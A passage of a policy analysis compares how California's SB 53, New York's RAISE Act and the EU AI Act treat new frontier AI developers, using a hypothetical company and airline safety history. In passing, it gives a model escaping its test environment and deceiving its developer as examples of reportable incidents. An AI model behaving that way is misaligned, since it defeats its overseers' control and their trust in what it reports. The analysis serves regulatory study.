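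Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. The law's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to large developers. A smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no penalty under it, although its safety staff can sue if it punishes them for speaking out.

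The legislature set these limits deliberately, writing that it wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but it accepted that such companies might one day pose catastrophic risks. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, lawmakers addressed opposition to the bill by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

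SB 53 doesn't mention a company's age. It gives relief to developers with low revenue, whether they are new or old. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a laboratory that Google founded tomorrow would qualify as a large developer as soon as it began training a frontier model, and would get no relief.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same two thresholds, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026). Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) explains that the original bill covered any company that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing to train such models. That test would have included a rich newcomer with little revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that an amendment replaced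 the test with California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent.

The amended text published by the New York State Senate requires every frontier developer to publish a short report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also have a safety framework and face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

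A large developer must file a disclosure statement with a state office and pay its share of the office's costs before it builds or runs a frontier model in New York. The statement lists the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Unlike a licensing body, the office does not judge whether the developer is safe. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office had opened registration by mid-November.

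Both states define critical safety incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone, and other harm generally counts only if it is catastrophic, such as a single incident that causes a billion dollars in damage. If a model escapes its test environment and hurts nobody, the developer usually has to report it only if the model deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Accidents at new airlines were too rare to support firm conclusions, but incidents were much more common and gave a clearer picture. AI regulators who hear mostly about deaths and disasters will likewise struggle to spot a dangerous new developer early.

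### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has no revenue threshold for developers of general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses systemic risk, meaning it could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Commission can also place models trained with fewer operations in this category.

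The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, give information about them to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It relaxes the first two duties for open-source models without systemic risk. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also run tests that include simulated attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

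A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to writing a safety framework, sending regulators a report on each model with systemic risk and, in most cases, letting independent experts test the model. Developers that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the Act.

The code lets small and medium-sized companies comply in simpler ways, and they can also ask the EU's AI Office for help. The EU usually defines these as companies with fewer than 250 staff and either annual revenue of at most €50 million or total assets of at most €43 million. A company needs to meet only one of the two financial limits, so one with 150 staff, no sales and $2 billion in the bank could qualify.

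Much of what a new AI developer discloses in Europe may never reach the public. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the EU requires developers to send their disclosures directly to regulators, while similar reports in California appear on the developer's website.

### One company under three laws

Suppose a company called Newco opens in San Francisco and New York in January 2027 with $2 billion from investors and no affiliates. In October it starts training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which costs about $280 million at the prices above. It releases the model in the United States and the EU in March 2028. Its revenue is zero in 2027, $60 million in 2028 and $700 million in 2029.

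| Date | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027: training starts | Incident reports, honest statements about risk, protection for safety staff | Incident reports, honest statements about risk | Notice to the Commission |
| March 2028: release | Adds a short public report | Adds a short public report | Adds documentation, copyright policy, risk testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports |
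| January 2029: third year begins | No change | No change | No change |
| January 2030: fourth year begins | Adds a safety framework, risk summaries and penalties | Adds the same, plus registration and fees | No change |

All three laws would cover Newco in its first two years, but only the EU would require it to assess and reduce the risks of its model. California and New York would not require a safety framework until Newco was three years old and its model had been on sale for 22 months. Under New York's original test, Newco would have counted as large as soon as it trained the model.

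The EU could also fine Newco when the two states could not. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Newco's 2028 revenue is $1.8 million, so its maximum fine would be €15 million, roughly a quarter of its revenue that year.

Illinois has gone further than either state on audits. *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) reports that the state's law, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of frontier models' safety practices. But this law, too, regulates large developers, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), so a company could release a frontier model before becoming large enough to be audited.

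### Could federal law override the states?

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. An executive order can't repeal state laws, but Congress can override them, and SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

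In June 2026, two House members, a Republican and a Democrat, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models." In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

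Senate negotiators went further in September. Their draft would also override state AI laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That power could keep a newcomer's unsafe model off the market, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't let the states stop a release on safety grounds.

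Congress had not settled on a federal standard by early December. The midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects state laws to keep differing but thinks a federal standard is possible.

The definition of "large" will matter as much to new developers as the override does. If Congress replaced the state laws with duties only for companies with high revenue, Newco would lose even its duty to report incidents, and the new duties wouldn't apply to it until its revenue grew enough.

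### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

The main objection to safety rules is that they protect established companies from competition. Much of the compliance cost is fixed, since writing a safety framework takes about as many lawyers and engineers at a small developer as at a large one. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.025 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $40 billion, but 17 percent of Newco's revenue in 2028. Established companies also have more lobbyists, and may persuade regulators to require practices they already follow. The public would then lose some of the benefits of competition.

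This is a serious argument against requiring a license for everyone who starts an AI company. A startup with $20 million would spend half of it in one year on a $10 million safety program. But such a company could not afford a training run of 10^26 operations at the prices above, so a rule that starts at that threshold would not apply to it. Newco pays its costs from investors' money, not sales, and $10 million is only 0.5 percent of what they have invested.

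The history of American airlines is some evidence that safety rules and new competitors can coexist. Dozens of airlines started after deregulation even though the FAA still had to approve them, so the old controls on routes and fares seem to have been the larger barrier to entry.

Duties that begin at a given level of capability also fit the race model, in which the most dangerous newcomer is one that almost catches the leader. A newcomer would have few duties until it became strong, and then the same duties as its rivals. But computing is only a rough measure of capability. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given capability every year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations in 2026 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2029, which is an eighth of the American threshold but still above the EU's.

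Newcomers would benefit most from this change because they can copy methods that incumbents paid to discover. Regulators could lower the threshold or screen models below it for dangerous abilities. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether "large frontier developer" covers "well-resourced" companies, so it could propose counting money raised as well as revenue.

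Governments can also phase in duties and pay for some of them. A newcomer might get free outside testing for its first two models and an extra year to write its full framework, but have to secure its models and report incidents from the start. SB 53 calls for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster with staff to train its users, but that part of the law takes effect only if the state funds it. Such help would lower the cost of entry. If more developers make the race more dangerous, even subsidized help with safety could raise the total risk by attracting companies that would otherwise have stayed out. Limiting the help to developers that have already begun a frontier training run would reduce this danger.

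### When should supervision end?

A short period of supervision can end before the risk peaks. GAO counted 176 incidents at airlines in their first five years of operation. Supervision lasting 18 months, the monitoring period for new truck companies, would have covered about 19 percent of them, compared with 31 percent for two years and 64 percent for three. These shares are rough, but the rate of incidents per flight also peaked in the third year.

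An AI developer's riskiest period may come when its initial funding runs low, since a company fighting to survive has a reason to rush a release or cut its safety staff. If Newco's sales stayed negligible and it spent $60 million a month, its $2 billion would last until October 2029. A two-year supervised period would end in December 2028, as the financial pressure was growing. Newco would also never reach $500 million in revenue, so California and New York would still apply their lightest requirements when it was in the most trouble. A supervisor could instead require developers to report when they have less than twelve months' money left, and then visit them more often.

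If Newco then went bankrupt, a new company might buy its model. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model, so a buyer that only ran the finished model might not be covered. New York requires a new disclosure statement when a frontier model changes owners, but only from large developers.

An old company can also come to resemble a new one in ways that matter for safety. Fast hiring can fill it with people who are still learning their jobs. A developer that moves from chatbots to agents that act on their own needs routines that nobody there has used before. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, then almost eleven years old. The suit alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public (California Attorney General's Office, *It's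 the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). No court had ruled on the claim, but a rule that relaxed supervision after a developer's first five years would have relaxed it for OpenAI years before the suit.

Supervisors could therefore restart the period of close attention after a merger, a change of owner, a year of very fast growth or the first release of a new kind of product. But frontier developers have been growing and releasing products so fast that nearly all of them would be under close attention nearly all the time. It would be simpler to supervise every developer that trains a frontier model, starting with its first large training run, and to use these events to decide which developer to visit next.
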